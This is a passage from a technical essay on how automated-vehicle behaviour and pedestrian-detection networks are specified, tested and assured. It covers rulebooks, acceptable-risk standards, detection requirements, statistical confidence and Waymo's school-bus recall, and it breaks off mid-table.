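A computer can check recorded drives against such formulas, and a planner can check a possible path before choosing it. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated German motorway rules into formulas of this kind in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), and applied them to recorded traffic. They drew on court decisions as well as statutes, because the statutes contain many words like "safe" and "necessary" that judges had already interpreted.

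In its basic form, the logic only evaluates a formula as true or false. If every available path breaks some formula, the result shows that no legal path exists but not which violation would be least bad. Extended versions measure how far a path is from satisfying a formula. That helps with a single rule, but not with comparing violations that have no common unit, such as a shortfall of half a metre and a delay of ten seconds.

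### Ranked rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a different method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule scores how badly a path violates it, and the rulebook ranks the rules by priority. One path is preferable to another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better.

Suppose that the van will stay for five minutes and that the people unloading it should have at least a metre of clearance:

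| Path | Shortfall in clearance to people | Standing in the lane beyond 60 seconds | Time over the solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 0 m | 240 s | 0 s |
| Wait a minute, then pass with full clearance | 0 m | 0 s | 6 s |
| Wait a minute, then squeeze past | 0.4 m | 0 s | 4 s |

If the engineer ranks the rules in the order of the columns, the second path is best, because squeezing past would violate the most important rule and waiting would violate the next. But if the engineer ranks the rule against crossing the solid line above the rule against standing in the lane, which looks like the more law-abiding choice, waiting is best. The car would then stay behind the van for as long as the van was there, even if that was five hours.

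The ranking is easy to read and dispute, which is an advantage over a formula that adds up weighted penalties. But it is rigid. Standing for one second beyond the 60-second limit outweighs any amount of time over the line, so the compromise between the two is hidden in the choice of 60 seconds. The method doesn't require a complete ranking, so a national regulator could fix the top of the list while manufacturers decide the rest. Shinde and colleagues treat safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency as constraints that apply together, without ranking them, and observe that specification is hardest where they conflict.

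In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi, Collin and colleagues (2021) compared a rulebook with people's driving preferences. They prepared 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and asked people which of two they preferred. Experts had written and ranked 14 rules without seeing these answers. The rulebook predicted the preferences fairly well, although some models trained on the answers did better. The disagreements helped identify rules that needed changing and rules that were missing. The study shows that a short ranked list can capture much of what people regard as good driving in a limited setting, but the driving people prefer may not be the safest. More recently, Shinde and colleagues cite simulations in which planners with ranked rules committed substantially fewer violations. This is evidence that vehicles can follow such lists, but not that the lists are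 right.

Neither method removes the need to specify how much risk is acceptable. If a rulebook's highest-priority rule is "no risk of collision" and every movement carries some risk, the best plan is always to keep the vehicle parked.

### How much risk is acceptable

British law requires companies to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company has to add a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose fitting a £400 sensor to each of 10,000 cars would prevent half a death, on average, over the life of the fleet. If the government values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £1 million. The sensors would cost £4 million, four times the benefit, but the law has no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. ALARP works well for deciding whether to add a sensor but is less helpful for deciding whether a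 new kind of vehicle should be on the road.

For that decision, regulators can compare the vehicle with what it replaces. French railways have long required a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. With cars, the difficulty is choosing which driver to compare against. The British Law Commissions asked the public about three candidates: a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no accident through her own fault, and the average driver. None won a majority. The government later proposed adopting the first, with 56% in favour and 39% against, according to the Department for Transport.

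In 2017, a German ethics commission recommended that automated vehicles cause less harm overall than human drivers, a standard known as a positive risk balance. The British Act's second aim is similar, and a vehicle can meet the first aim but not the second. For example, if automated cars cause 20% less harm per kilometre but are so convenient that people travel 50% further, total harm rises by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2).

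Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport decided against one because small early fleets will not produce enough data for a statistically sound answer, and because collision figures are available only after the vehicles are on the road. These reasons justify not making authorisation depend on a target, but they are weaker grounds for having no target at all, since the government must report on the fleet's performance every year and will need something to compare it with.

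### When total harm falls and one group's rises

Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, accept that introducing automated vehicles early might save many lives. They cite an estimate of 500,000 over fifty years if vehicles go into service as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers. Their objection is that a total conceals who bears the remaining risk. An invented city shows the problem:

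| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated vehicles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 25 | −35 |
| Pedestrians | 25 | 18 | −7 |
| Cyclists | 15 | 21 | +6 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | −36 |

The city has a positive risk balance, with deaths down by 36%, but 40% more cyclists die. Cyclists don't benefit from the comfort of the new cars and never agreed to take on more risk. Principle 6 of the British draft is meant to prevent this by ruling out a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but the draft doesn't define "disproportionate" or list the groups. If the city counted pedestrians and cyclists together as vulnerable road users, their deaths would fall from 40 to 39, and the report wouldn't show the rise in cyclist deaths. A testable version of the principle has to name the groups in advance and set a limit for each, such as no rise in deaths per kilometre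 travelled.

Menon and Alexander explain that several designs can satisfy ALARP but distribute risk differently, so ALARP alone doesn't determine which design to choose. A more sensitive detector misses fewer cyclists but brakes more often for objects that aren't there, which puts the people in the car behind at risk. Choosing the sensitivity is partly a decision about how to divide risk between these groups. The manufacturer makes that decision, but its engineers are mostly not the people exposed to the risk.

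### The dispute over the trolley problem

Public debate about such choices has focused on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. For cars, the question is whom a vehicle should hit if it must hit somebody.

Burton and colleagues consider this misleading for designers. Engineers would try to keep the vehicle out of the situation through cautious driving and early braking, rather than specify such a choice as part of the intended function. Where a collision is unavoidable, they would use a general strategy such as minimising the energy of the impact. Burton and colleagues also object on philosophical grounds that the thought experiment assumes everything except the number of victims is equal. On a street, small differences in circumstances can change what is right, and no manufacturer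 can imagine all of them in advance. Menon and Alexander add that the usual versions assume abilities that vehicles don't have. A car can't weigh one life against another if it can't reliably tell a pedestrian from a bicycle.

These arguments work against the dramatic version of the dilemma, but ordinary driving involves the same choice in the form of small differences in risk. Menon and Alexander describe a car with a small car on its left and a truck on its right. Keeping closer to the small car is safer for the car's own occupants, because a collision with it would hurt them less, while keeping closer to the truck is safer for other road users. Suppose that moving 30 centimetres towards the truck reduces injuries outside the car from 3 to 2 per ten million such passes and raises injuries inside it from 1 to 1.5. In a fleet that makes 100 million passes a year, ten fewer people outside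 the cars would be injured each year and five more inside them. No single pass looks like a dilemma, and cautious driving doesn't avoid the choice, because the car has to be somewhere in its lane.

Even a rule to minimise the energy of an impact involves a choice about whom to protect. A car that must hit either a wall at 20 km/h or a cyclist at 15 km/h would release less energy by hitting the cyclist. An engineer who notices this will add a rule to protect people outside the car, which ranks their safety above that of the occupants.

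Burton and colleagues are right that a list of imagined victims is no basis for a specification, but lane position, detector sensitivity and the rule for unavoidable impacts all distribute risk, and somebody should decide on them openly. The method they propose for ethical questions in design, reflective equilibrium, suits this task. It comes from moral philosophy, and people use it to compare general principles with their judgements about particular cases, revising either until the two fit. For lane position, a company could start with the principle of reducing total injuries, calculate the resulting risk to each group, and show the results to cyclists and lorry drivers as well as its customers. If these groups find the results unacceptable, the company has to change the lane position or explain why the principle should stand.

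## Setting requirements for the learned component

Rules about following distances and solid lines apply to a whole vehicle. A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images cannot stop a car, so an engineer has to work out what "stop for pedestrians" requires of the network's output. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers "detect a pedestrian in the road" too superficial. This requirement doesn't specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and level of occlusion the network should detect one, or how many times in a row it can miss one before the vehicle does something unsafe.

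### From stopping to missed frames

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, derived such requirements for a car that approaches a crossing at 60 km/h, in daylight, on a British road. Its camera takes 30 images a second, and a network draws a box around each pedestrian:

| Subject | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
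| Whole vehicle | Stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing | To avoid hitting anyone |
| Detection distance | Identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing from 50 metres away | The car needs this distance to stop comfortably |
| Position | Place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position | This leaves a sufficient safety margin |
| Missed detections | Miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five | The next component ignores changes that last a single frame |

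Some of the meaning gets lost on the way down this table. The researchers assume braking that takes 20 km/h off the speed every second, or 5.6 m/s². From 60 km/h the car then needs

16.7² / (2 × 5.6) ≈ 25 metres

which is only half of the 50 metres. The car takes 1.5 seconds to cover the other half. That would be a reasonable allowance for recognising the pedestrian and starting to brake, but the paper does not explain the difference. If a supplier later fits a slower computer, nobody can tell from the figure "50 metres" how much of the allowance is left. An engineer should therefore record the calculation next to the requirement.

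The word "close" loses more. Gauerhof and colleagues treat anyone within one metre of the crossing as about to cross, which they rightly call conservative. They also assume that people further away will not cross before the car arrives, and this is not conservative at all. Someone who starts four metres away and walks at 1.4 metres per second comes within one metre of the crossing after about 2.1 seconds. By then the car is 14 metres away, and even an emergency stop at 8 m/s² takes 17. The network can meet every requirement in the table and the car will still be unable to stop in time. (The researchers simplified the scenario on purpose, and they also assume that people cross only at the crossing.)

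When engineers express the position requirement in pixels, the physical error it permits depends on distance. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the network must locate a feature within five pixels. If one pixel covers 4 cm at 50 metres, five pixels cover 20 cm at that distance but only 4 cm at 10 metres. Errors in the estimated distance to a pedestrian can be much larger. Gauerhof and colleagues allow a box to be up to 10% taller than the pedestrian. With a box 10% too tall, a system that judges distance by apparent height would place someone 50 metres away at about 45 metres, which is nine times the permitted error. Their car has a stereo camera, which can measure distance in another way, but a company that copied the requirement for a car with a single camera could easily miss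 the problem.

Another AMLAS example requires the network to identify whether people are present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. If engineers calculate accuracy over all frames and 95% of them show an empty crossing, a network that never reports anyone would pass with a score of 0.95. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure for this sort of reason. They add that errors of the same kind can do different amounts of harm. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than reading it as 30 mph.

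### Why misses come in runs

Suppose that the network misses a particular pedestrian in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in five given frames in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 0.0000003. If whatever hides her in one frame also hides her in the next four, the chance is 5%, which is 160,000 times as high. Intermediate cases depend on how likely one miss is to follow another:

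| Chance of missing her again after a miss | Chance of missing her in five given frames |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.00003% |
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 100% | 5% |

The average miss rate is 5% in every row.

Real streets are probably closer to the bottom of the table, because little changes from one frame to the next. A pedestrian walking at normal speed moves about 5 cm between frames. The low sun behind her, the parked van in front of her legs and the dark coat against a dark hedge are still there in the next image. The car can tolerate five missed frames, which last only a sixth of a second, but a run of 45 uses up the whole 1.5 seconds. If each miss is 90% likely to lead to another, this happens to about one pedestrian in 2,000. If misses were independent, it would practically never happen.

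Gauerhof and colleagues tested a network on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, and found that misses depended heavily on such lasting conditions. Averaged over a range of settings for false alarms, the network missed 8% of pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall when nothing covered them, and 26% when something hid more than three quarters of them. For pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall, the figures were 47% and 62%. These results are for single images, and no car would drive with such a detector. The researchers could not test the limit of one frame in five because they lacked software to track each person from frame to frame.

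Such figures can easily mislead. The network missed 39% of the small, unobstructed pedestrians in snow, compared with 47% in the whole collection. But this difference is weak evidence about driving in winter, because the snow was lying on the ground, not falling, and the videos came from only five locations.

The limit of one frame in five does not fit the danger very well. If misses are independent and occur in 5% of frames, 2.3% of all groups of five frames contain at least two misses, so the network often breaks the limit in a way that hardly matters. Read as an average over all pedestrians, it would also permit the rain-cape fault, in which the network misses some people completely. A better requirement limits the length of a run for each person and applies separately to each difficult condition. With invented numbers, it might read:

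- In low sun, in rain, with dark clothing and with partial cover, the network shall not miss a pedestrian for more than five frames in a row.
- This applies from 50 metres onwards to anyone with at least a quarter of the body in view.
- It shall hold for at least 99.9% of pedestrians in each condition.

Burton recommends limits on successive errors and on how errors are distributed across kinds of input. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a network's performance separately for each situation.

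The new requirement also changes how much testing is enough. A set of 40,000 frames is only 22 minutes of video. If each pedestrian is in view for four seconds, it contains about 333 people. Even if the network passes with all of them, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence only that it fails for fewer than 0.9% of people. To claim a 99.9% success rate with the same confidence, she needs about 3,000 people in each condition and no failures.

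Other parts of the car can compensate for some of the network's errors. Tracking software can use a person's earlier positions to fill in a short run of missed detections, but only if the network has detected her at least once. Radar is unaffected by glare. Hawkins and colleagues accept that such redundancy can make the requirements on the network less strict, though the engineer then has to show that the same conditions do not cause both the network and its backup to fail.

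### What the training data have to contain

The network learns what a pedestrian looks like from examples, so requirements on the network lead to requirements on the data. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 14 of these and checked JAAD against them:

| Property | Example of a requirement | Result for JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Crossings are of types found on UK roads | The videos come from North America and Eastern Europe and show no pelican crossings, a British type with push-button signals |
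| Coverage | The data include a sufficient range of weather, light, people and distances | There is no fog, no sunset and nobody running, and most people are much closer than 50 metres |
| Label quality | Every pedestrian has a label, with a box at most 10% too large | There is little information on how anyone checked the labels |
| Balance | No class or feature is under-represented | The user of a public dataset has little control over this |

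The collection also had no people with umbrellas or waterproof jackets, a serious gap for use in Britain, and no images from a worn or scratched lens. The researchers expected a public dataset to fail. Their exercise is useful because it produced a list of what to film next, which a single score for the network would not have provided.

All five of Gauerhof and colleagues' requirements on coverage contain the word "sufficient", which leaves open the hardest question, how much coverage is enough. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues' *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* gives a medical example with a clear answer: if UK hospitals use four models of MRI scanner, the data must include scans from all four. Nobody can count the kinds of pedestrian in this way, but an engineer can define "sufficient" by the network's performance, for instance by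 adding images of people with umbrellas until the network misses them no more often than people without umbrellas. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest a similar comparison between people in groups and people on their own.

A dataset can be balanced in one respect and badly unbalanced in another. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney injury. Men accounted for 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for women too. The data could have met a requirement for equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and still had this imbalance.

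A training set acts as an unwritten specification, most clearly through its labels. Annotators need to be told whether a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, and how to label a man getting out of a car. Suppose they are told to skip anyone who is more than three quarters hidden, because drawing those boxes is slow and unreliable. The network then learns to treat a head above a parked car as background. If the test images are labelled the same way, the test doesn't count missing that person as an error. The company has in effect specified that its cars may ignore people who are mostly hidden, and the only written record of this is a line in the annotation manual. A safety engineer should review that manual as carefully as any list of requirements.

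Even experts with clear instructions disagree. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists agreed on the reference labels through discussion instead of by majority vote. Whether a model passes can therefore depend on how people settled their disagreements. For the crossing, AMLAS suggests recording each pedestrian's position at the point of the body nearest the road. Without such a rule, one annotator may mark the middle of a person and another the leading foot, and that difference uses up much of the 50 cm tolerance before the network makes any error.

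Picardi and colleagues recommend that a separate team assemble the final test data, withhold it from the developers and look for rare and difficult cases. This prevents developers from tuning the network to the test. A separate test team won't reveal a bad labelling rule, however, if both teams use the same labelling manual.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the existing car safety standards to components like this network. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full international standard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers have to derive the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's and choose a design that can meet them. They have to treat each dataset as a product with its own life cycle, from requirements through collection and checking to maintenance. They also have to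 test the system, analyse the causes of its errors, plan how to monitor it on the road, and bring the results together in an assurance argument.

The document organises the work but does not prescribe target values, such as a permitted miss rate for pedestrians. Researchers have not settled how to choose them. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) note that it is often unclear how the usual measures relate to safety requirements or how to select target values. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) finds the same limitation in earlier work on pedestrian detection. However, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used the AMLAS process to produce a full safety case for the pedestrian detector of an emergency braking system, so the process is workable for at least one narrow function.

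### How far to trust a test score

Suppose a network must detect at least 98% of pedestrians, and it passes 39,800 of 40,000 independent tests, or 99.5%. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, argue that such a score is a weak basis for a safety argument by itself, because it depends on the quality of the test data and on how well the people who chose the data understood the operating environment.

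They express these doubts in subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, with a total of 1. For r passes and s failures:

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The constant 2 keeps a few tests from producing near-certainty. With 40,000 tests, u is only 0.00005 if the engineer trusts the tests completely.

Suppose that she has found some wrong labels and doubts that the test streets represent the whole town. She trusts the test set to 98.5% and treats the other 1.5% as uncertainty. She multiplies b and d by 0.985 and adds the remainder to u, which gives b = 0.980, d = 0.005 and u = 0.015. The best single estimate, which counts half of the uncertainty as success, falls to 98.76%. But a cautious engineer uses the lower end of the range that contains the true rate with 95% probability. *A deductive approach to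 safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) does this in an example with traffic signs. Here the lower end is about 96.3%, so the network misses its target.

Because of this small doubt, her 40,000 tests leave an uncertainty of 0.015, the same as 131 fully trusted tests would. Another 40,000 on the same streets with the same annotators would not help, so she has to check the labels or film elsewhere.

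The method's weakness is that the 1.5% is a judgement. If she had chosen 0.5%, the lower end would be 98.2% and the network would pass. With 5%, it would be about 90%. The calculation makes the judgement visible, so a reviewer can dispute it, but the calculation cannot show that the judgement is right. For label errors, *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) proposes a simpler alternative, which is to assume that every wrong label hides a failure. If a recheck of a sample finds 1% of labels wrong, the failure rate on the test is at most about 0.5% + 1% = 1.5%. This replaces the judgement with a measurement, but it does not account for unrepresentative streets.

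Herd and Burton applied their method to a network for recognising traffic signs. According to Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, the network detected 98% of the relevant signs in the test, but a conservative estimate of its detection rate was 96%. The estimate fell to about 95% when they accounted for the network's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

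### Driving models without a separate perception output

All these requirements apply to a list of detected objects. An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a planned path and may never produce such a list. The engineer then can't apply a limit on missed frames and has to specify what the car does instead. At the crossing, she can require the car to begin braking at least 25 metres away whenever a pedestrian is in view from 50 metres. She doesn't have to divide the 1.5 seconds between perception and planning, or add a safety margin at each boundary.

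When a single end-to-end model drives the car, the safety evidence has to come mostly from the behaviour of the whole car. The Halos Safety Evaluation Framework from NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for automated driving, describes a mix of road tests, simulation and monitoring of cars in service. Each of these tests provides less information than it would for a system with a separate pedestrian detector. If a car takes four seconds to approach a crossing, engineers can measure how early a separate detector found the pedestrian and how often it lost track of her, but with an end-to-end model they may learn only that the car stopped, perhaps because the car in front did.

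Developers can train the model to produce an object list as well. After a collision, the list helps engineers decide whether to fix the detection or the driving decision. It can also supply the vehicle positions needed to run a simple safety rule, such as a minimum following distance, alongside the model.

The argument against requiring a list of detected objects is that the list discards information. An entry such as "pedestrian, 1.2 metres from the kerb" omits that she is looking at her phone, or that a ball has just rolled into the road in front of her. If the planner receives only the list, whoever defined its entries has decided what the car can respond to, and the semantic gap has moved to that definition. If the planner receives everything and the list is an extra output, the list may have little to do with how the car drives. For example, the model could report every pedestrian correctly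 but brake only when other cars do.

Engineers can test for this by editing recorded scenes. They remove the pedestrian but leave the other cars braking, or keep the pedestrian and remove the braking, and see whether the planned path changes as it should. They can also require the path to stop before the crossing whenever the list contains a pedestrian on it, and count every case where it doesn't as a failure.

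It seems best to let the planner use more than the list and to keep the list as a check. A second detector, trained separately on other data, is a stronger check than an extra output of the same model because it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the first. But it needs more computing power, and the engineer still has to write requirements for its missed frames and training data.

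## Judging whether the specification is complete enough, and amending it in service

An engineer who has written requirements for the whole vehicle and its learned components still has to judge whether they omit anything important. Nobody can prove that they cover everything that matters on a town street. She can look for omissions and estimate how much remains unseen, but she also needs a way to change the specification once the vehicle is on the road.

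### Why testing misses omissions

Engineers normally derive tests from the specification, so if it doesn't mention school buses, the tests probably won't include one. Even if a school bus turns up by chance during a test drive, the engineers have no expected result for it. A car that drives past while children are getting off will pass, because it hit nothing and broke no written rule. Repeating the tests a thousand times would increase confidence that the car meets the specification, but wouldn't show what the specification lacks.

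To find an omission in a specification, engineers need an idea of acceptable behaviour that comes from outside the specification. Independent reviewers bring their own. For example, a school-bus driver would soon ask what a self-driving car does when a bus extends its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios both have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 missing scenarios and another finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If her 30 are also 60% of all the missing scenarios, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. Together they have found 46, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same things, which is likely if they have worked together for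 years.

Field data can contain events that no reviewer imagined. Software can compare each recorded event with the listed scenarios and send unmatched events to a person. But if the software classifies every stopped bus as a "large stationary vehicle", it will find a match for a school bus with its lights flashing and won't send that event to anyone. Engineers should therefore also review a random sample of the matched events and every event in which somebody had to brake hard.

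In simulation, engineers can vary a scenario thousands of times and look for any collision or near miss, whether or not a written rule covers it. This is a good way to find sensible rules that lead to a crash when combined. But it cannot reveal a missing rule about stop arms if the simulated buses have no stop arms.

Engineers can also write counter-arguments into the assurance argument itself. The argument patterns of Hawkins and colleagues mark "assurance claim points", where engineers must justify their confidence in a part of the argument, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, describe three kinds of doubt that an argument should answer. Suppose a company claims that its car stays stopped for school buses because it did so in 500 tests:

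- The claim may be false. A video shows one of the cars driving on.
- The evidence may be unsound. Some of the 500 test records are wrong.
- The claim may not follow from the evidence. Every test lasted less than 20 seconds, and the car might lose patience after 30.

Each doubt stays in the argument until someone answers it with evidence. The people who wrote the argument have little reason to look for its worst weakness, so a company should have someone else look for it.

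### Estimating how many events are of an unseen kind

The Good-Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates how often something new will turn up. Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 events, and 120 kinds of event appear in the log exactly once. The estimated probability that the next event is of a kind not yet in the log is

120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

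This is because 120 of the 10,000 logged events are the only ones of their kind, so an event picked at random from the log has a 1.2% chance of being of a kind not found among the other 9,999. The next event on the road is in almost the same position, so the fleet should expect about 120 of the next 10,000 events to be of kinds that the log lacks. Chance could shift the 1.2% estimate by two or three tenths of a percentage point.

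The rule assumes that events are independent and that their probabilities stay the same. If 300 cars pass one street festival, the log contains 300 festival events from a single occasion, and a rare event looks common. The estimate also depends on what counts as a "kind" of event. It will be zero if an engineer files every event under "traffic", and may be close to 100% if the engineer treats every combination of weather, street and clothing as a separate kind.

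The assumption that probabilities are constant fails when the environment changes. A log from July contains few American school buses because most schools are closed, so it is a poor guide to how often a car will meet them once term starts. New software also changes which events occur, because people react differently to a car that drives differently.

The 1.2% doesn't measure danger either, because the cases it counts might be mostly odd-looking trailers or might include a flooded underpass. The estimate is more useful for comparisons. If it is 1% in one district and 4% in another, the engineers know that their list of scenarios fits the second district worse.

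### How far a fleet must drive without a collision

Engineers can also ask how much collision-free driving would support a claim about safety. Let m be the mean distance between collisions that they want to demonstrate. If collisions are independent and occur at a constant rate, a fleet with exactly that mean will cover a distance x without one with probability e^(−x/m). For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%, which gives

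x = m × ln 20 ≈ 3.0 × m

To demonstrate a mean of 3.85 million km between collisions, the fleet has to drive about 11.5 million km without a collision. If it has one collision, the required distance rises to about 18.3 million km.

A large fleet can do this quickly. An October 2025 notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). At that rate, 11.5 million km takes less than four weeks. Deaths are much rarer than collisions. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it matched the US fatality rate at the time. At two million miles a week, that takes more than two and a half years.

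Few versions of the software stay in service that long, and strictly speaking the count starts again with each one. Engineers can argue that a small update leaves most of the earlier evidence valid, but they have to know which behaviour the update could have changed. This is difficult when part of the software is a trained network.

### Whether redundancy reduces the data needed

A redundant design can cut the data needed by a hundredfold or more, at least on paper. Suppose a car may miss a pedestrian in no more than one encounter in 100 million. Engineers would need about 300 million encounters without a miss to show this directly. Now give the car a camera system and a separate radar system, and let it brake if either detects someone. If the two fail independently, each may miss one pedestrian in 10,000, because

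0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million. About 30,000 encounters without a miss would be enough to support the claim for each system.

The reduction in testing depends almost entirely on the camera system and the radar failing independently. If 1% of the camera system's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss, the pair misses one pedestrian in a million, which is a hundred times too many. To check independence directly, the engineers would have to see how the radar performs when the camera system has failed. The camera system misses once in 10,000 encounters, so collecting 30,000 misses would take the 300 million encounters they wanted to avoid. They can find misses faster by testing in fog, glare and darkness, but then they have to think of all the conditions that matter.

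Redundant sensors also can't correct a wrong rule. A car can detect a stopped school bus twice and still drive past it.

### The argument from good outcomes

One could object that this effort is unnecessary if the cars turn out to be safe. Nobody has a complete specification of a human driver either. If a fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers would over the same distance, it is safer, even if its documentation is incomplete.

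The best evidence for this view comes from Waymo, whose researchers carried out the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison, covering 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the cars had 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Of the eleven crash types in the study, crashes between vehicles at intersections had the largest reduction. ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections* reports 96% fewer of these crashes with injuries, and the 95% confidence interval is 87% to 99%.

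Waymo's researchers have an interest in the result, but other data support their findings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found 81% fewer injury crashes in July 2026, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than among drivers in general and still 90% fewer than among drivers of newer cars with driver assistance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require estimating mileage. If injury crashes fall by 79% overall and by 96% at intersections, the intersection share should shrink to about a fifth of its former size (0.04 / 0.21). This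 method covers every company that reports crashes to the regulator, and its results are consistent with the direction of Waymo's findings, though it gives no crash rates.

These results are a strong reason to let the cars continue where they already drive, even though the specification has gaps. They are weaker evidence about rare severe crashes and about how the cars will perform in new places or after software changes.

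### What the averages leave open

Over about 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55. That implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. With only three, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99% because of chance alone, even if the human benchmark were exact. The result is still impressive, but the distance is too short to show much about deaths. The US average is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would average about three deaths over this distance, and would have two or fewer about 40% of the time.

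The averages also combine very different places. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89% of the miles, and Austin and Atlanta for the other 11%. In the IIHS study, the reduction in crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, although Streetsblog USA notes that inconsistent police reporting may explain some of the difference. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. A new city may have different signals or storms, which an average from Phoenix does not cover.

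Software changes make old results less relevant. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so the 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed study came before the August 2025 release that led to its school-bus recall. According to the IIHS study, as quoted in Claims Journal, current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion. That study had only 64 driverless crashes, too few to compare one release with the next.

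A comparison with human drivers can also leave out the decision that mattered. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver in Waymo's model would have hit her at about 14 mph.

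That comparison starts when the child appears. Braking over a fixed distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed, here at least

17² − 6² = 253

The same braking would have stopped a car that started at 15 mph before it reached her, because the square of that speed is only 225. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a careful driver might have slowed down before anyone ran out. The specification has to cover how fast to pass a double-parked car outside a school, however quickly the car can react. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools.

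Crash statistics can show that a fleet is doing well overall, but they can reveal poor performance only after somebody has been hurt or nearly hurt. A specification lets engineers count violations that happened to injure nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus.

### Noticing the school-bus violations

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to break this rule repeatedly in Austin and Atlanta.

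Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the assumptions made at design time still hold, and deciding in advance how to respond to an alert. In practice, a company has to choose what to count and at what count it will restrict the service. It then has to find the cause, change the requirement and collect new evidence that the change works.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's chronology. On 22 September 2025, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month while analysing a rise in such events. The company installed new software between 5 and 17 November, finishing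 eight weeks after the first known event.

Austin's school district (Austin ISD) had a better indicator, because cameras on its buses record every vehicle that passes. They capture violations that a car would not log because its software wrongly classified proceeding as allowed. In a letter to Waymo, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week.

A company can use such a count as a trigger for restricting the service. Suppose it is prepared to accept one violation every four weeks in a city while it investigates each one. The table compares two triggers:

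| Violations in one week that trigger a restriction | False alarms at the accepted rate | Average delay at 1.5 violations a week |
|---|---|---|
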